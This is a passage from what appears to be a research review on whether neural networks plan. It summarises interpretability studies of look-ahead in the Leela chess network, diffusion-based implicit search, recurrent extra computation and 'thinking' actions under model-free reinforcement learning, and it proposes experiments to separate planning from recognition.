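Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's policy network without its search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not. This selection favours positions where simple rules of thumb fail.

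Most of the analysis concerns the player's second move in the winning line, after the opponent has replied. Chess programmers count each player's turn separately, so this is the third move. Jenner and colleagues made three main findings:

- **Causal importance.** They ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original. At the tenth layer, doing this for the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.
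- **Flow of information.** In a transformer, components called attention heads move information between positions. One head often carries information from the third move's destination to that of the first. Cutting this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions.
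- **Readable moves.** A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

Leela's network has to produce its first move from a single pass, so the information about the third move must arise during that pass. This is good evidence that deliberation can happen without an outer loop or search program. However, Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't show that Leela compares lines.

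Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found effects of the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The probe for the seventh move was weak but still did better than on a random network. The effects also varied with the pattern of squares in the solution, and one important attention head mattered most in lines that end in checkmate.

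Cruz then studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves a probability of about one half each. Disturbing the square of the later move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other line. The network therefore seems to process two continuations at once. The result doesn't require a separate step that compares them, because the probabilities add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the others. DRC's competing routes work in a similar way. Cruz says he cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

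These findings don't bear on whether model-free training produces planning because, as Jenner and colleagues note, this version of Leela learned from the results of an earlier model's tree searches. The findings do show that this kind of distillation can give a network a procedure for looking ahead, as well as a store of good answers. The evidence that a network can acquire such a procedure without search to imitate still comes mainly from DRC.

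### Correct solutions that disappear

A network may compute a good continuation without using it to choose its final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases in the same Leela network. They found the move the network would play after each layer by switching off the later layers' contributions and passing the result to the output stage. These intermediate policies were meaningful but weak. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

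For some puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right answer but the final layer gave a wrong one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. To collect a difficult set, they applied the filters of Jenner and colleagues but kept the puzzles that the full network failed. They also required the network to find each later move in the solution once the earlier moves were on the board. This left 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead of the correct move.

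The network still looked ahead in these positions. The third move's destination had the same unusual influence, and cutting the connection from it again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct first move still ranked first just before the network's last sublayer.

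Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They scored each legal move by its effect on features such as king safety and threats, using formulas from an old version of Stockfish. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety. They then changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

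Most of the answers are sacrifices or checks, and making the network more aggressive would help with such puzzles anyway, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the network had already computed the solutions. In the general set, the same change solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. But it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so finding the answer at an earlier layer does seem to matter.

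When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training rule did not cause the errors. These positions probably never came up in training, and a preference that suits ordinary games carried over to them. The full engine also recovers the solutions with enough search.

Bush and colleagues require a plan to influence the agent's action, and in the forgotten puzzles it does, since cutting the look-ahead connection makes the correct move even less likely. But a plan can influence an action without determining it, so an agent can deliberate at the moment of action, reach the right conclusion and still do something else. Failing a behavioural test therefore doesn't show that the agent didn't plan.

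### Training a policy to predict what comes next

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a chess network called DiffuSearch to look ahead explicitly, which Leela was not designed to do. Given a position, it outputs its next move, the resulting position, the opponent's reply, the position after that, and so on for four moves. It learned from lines in which Stockfish chose the moves for both sides.

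The network generates this sequence by diffusion, a method best known from image generators, rather than from left to right. It starts with noise in place of every future symbol and fills in the sequence over 20 rounds. After each round, it resets the symbols it predicted with the least confidence. The first move can therefore change after the network has drafted later parts of the sequence.

Trained on 10,000 games, DiffuSearch chose the same move as Stockfish 41.3% of the time. An ordinary policy network of the same size did so 22.1% of the time, or 27.3% with 100 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. In a tournament, DiffuSearch finished far behind Stockfish but 542 rating points ahead of the version with tree search. That version was a weak opponent because its value network had learned from little data, and search helps little when the value estimates are poor. After training on 100,000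 games, DiffuSearch solved 58.5% of its test puzzles. A transformer of similar size from Ruoss and colleagues, with 9 million weights, had solved 88.9% of a puzzle set from the same source after training on 10 million games, without predicting the future.

The most informative experiment varied the futures that the network learned to predict:

| Future in the training data | Agreement with Stockfish |
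|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and random positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they really lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

About nine tenths of the gain came from futures in which the moves after the first were random, so they followed the rules of chess but were useless as plans. Ye and colleagues conclude that the network needs valid dynamics. The result also suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning how pieces move, which would improve a network's choices even if it never considered a good continuation.

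Other evidence fits implicit search better. DiffuSearch's agreement with Stockfish rose as Ye and colleagues added layers and had it predict further ahead, and rose modestly with more rounds of diffusion. After 10,000 games, the first position it predicted was always right, but only about half of the moves it predicted three steps later were legal. DiffuSearch has a model in Sutton and Barto's sense and uses it before acting, so it comes close to decision-time planning. However, it settles on a single line, and the method doesn't require it to evaluate alternatives.

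### More computation with the same number of weights

In most networks, more computation also means more weights, so it is hard to tell which of them improved the result. Ghugare and colleagues separated the two with a small recurrent block that a network applies $N$ times to the same observation before it acts. If $c_i$ is the network's memory after $i$ rounds, the block computes

$$c_{i+1} = f_i \odot c_i + (1 - f_i) \odot I_i$$

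where $I_i$ is new content and $f_i$ sets how much of the old memory stays. The number of weights is the same for every $N$.

They trained such networks from scratch on 31 tasks. In some of them, an agent on a grid carries boxes to targets. In Lights Out, pressing a switch flips its neighbours, and the agent has to reach a given pattern. On some tasks, using ten rounds instead of one improved performance up to tenfold. On the 4 × 5 version of Lights Out, a network with ten rounds solved 72.3% of training tasks, while a deep residual network with about five times as many weights and twice the computation solved 0.3%. On the hardest box task, though, the two performed almost equally, at 99.6% and 98.8%. The recurrent network usually did better on test tasks with longer solutions than any in training, which is consistent with the second theorem.

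Ghugare and colleagues also tested whether the extra rounds help because an agent that computes more explores better and so collects better data. They trained a five-round agent on data that a one-round agent had collected, and it did far better than the one-round agent. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network could compute rather than from better exploration.

Ghugare and colleagues also measured where in an episode the extra rounds of computation matter, by replacing a five-round policy with a one-round policy for the next $n$ moves and calculating the value lost. On the hardest box task, the loss was greatest in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero once most boxes were in place. A planner would show this pattern because early choices have the most consequences, but so would any network if early positions were harder to judge. Ghugare and colleagues didn't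 examine what their networks represent from one round to the next.

### Thinking as an action

An agent can also choose to compute for longer. Some recent language models learn, by model-free reinforcement learning, to write out reasoning before they answer. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask when such training would favour thinking, given that thinking earns no reward and does not change the world.

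One formal model of thinking adds a thought state to the ordinary decision problem, along with thought actions that change only this state. Each thought takes a time step, so it discounts later rewards by another factor of $\gamma$. An optimal policy therefore never thinks, because any choice it could reach after $k$ thoughts would be worth more if made at once, without the discount $\gamma^k$.

Thinking can still appear while the agent learns. Suppose the corridor agent has two thought states. Its policy always goes left in the default state and always goes right in the other. One thought moves the agent from the default state to the other. The table gives the value of each option in the default state if the agent then follows its current policy.

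| Cell | Go left | Go right | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.365 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.328 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 1 | 0.9 |

After one round of policy improvement, the agent thinks in cells 1 to 3 and goes right without thinking in cell 4. In later rounds it learns to go right without thinking in cell 3, then in cells 2 and 1, and by the fourth round it no longer thinks in any cell. Hanna and Corrado saw the same progression in a longer corridor. They proved that policy improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought only if the current policy does better from the new thought state. Thinking therefore helps only if the agent already has a better policy that a thought can trigger. With a discount factor of 0.9, each further thought must raise the value by more than a ninth.

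To test whether language models meet this condition, Hanna and Corrado gave 11 of them sums of five four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose in every model when the prompt included the partial sums, in one case from 0.9% to 95.2%. This shows that such thoughts are valuable, but because the researchers supplied the partial sums, it doesn't show that the models would have produced them.

They also built an example without language. A transformer first imitated a player who wandered between two corners of a 5 × 5 grid and announced each change of destination with a symbol, A or B. It then had to learn to visit one corner and then the other, with a reward only at the end. The network that could output the symbols learned much faster than the same network without them, and networks without the earlier training learned nothing. The successful agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked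 to the second.

The symbols improved the agent's choices at the moment of action, but each one only switched on a stored skill, and the agent didn't need to predict where that skill would take it. Hanna and Corrado say that thinking, on their account, involves no forward prediction or search, although it leads to a better choice in the current state, as decision-time planning does. Computation at the moment of action is therefore not enough for planning. Ghugare and colleagues dispute that extra computation helps mainly by drawing on earlier training, since their own networks started from scratch. The two results are compatible because the first concerns thoughts that the policy selects and the second concerns computation within the policy.

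### Which gains would count as planning

Extra computation can help an agent gather information from different parts of the board, select a stored skill or represent a more complicated rule. It counts as planning only if the agent uses it to work out the consequences of the actions it could take now.

The comparison should keep the weights and the observation fixed. Guez and colleagues met this condition when they gave DRC thinking steps. Comparing networks trained separately with one and five rounds does not meet it, because the networks may have learned different rules.

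The gain should also depend on how far away the decisive consequence is. One could build pairs of Sokoban levels that look equally complicated, with a tempting first push that blocks a box after two more pushes in one level and after ten in the other. A network that follows consequences step by step should need more time for the second level. If the time needed depended only on how unusual the level looked, recognition would be the better explanation. In the agent of Rusch and colleagues, computation grows with the number of remaining pushes, which suggests planning, but they didn't control for how hard each position was to judge.

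The strongest evidence would come from removing a network's predictions while leaving it the same time to compute. In DRC, researchers could give the network its usual thinking steps but keep clearing the path channels, where the routes form. If the extra steps still improved its play, the gain would have to come from something other than extending routes. Clearing an equal number of other channels would show whether any damage was specific to the path channels. In Leela, researchers could block the attention heads that follow the pieces' moves at successive layers and see whether the later layers still improve on the earlier ones.
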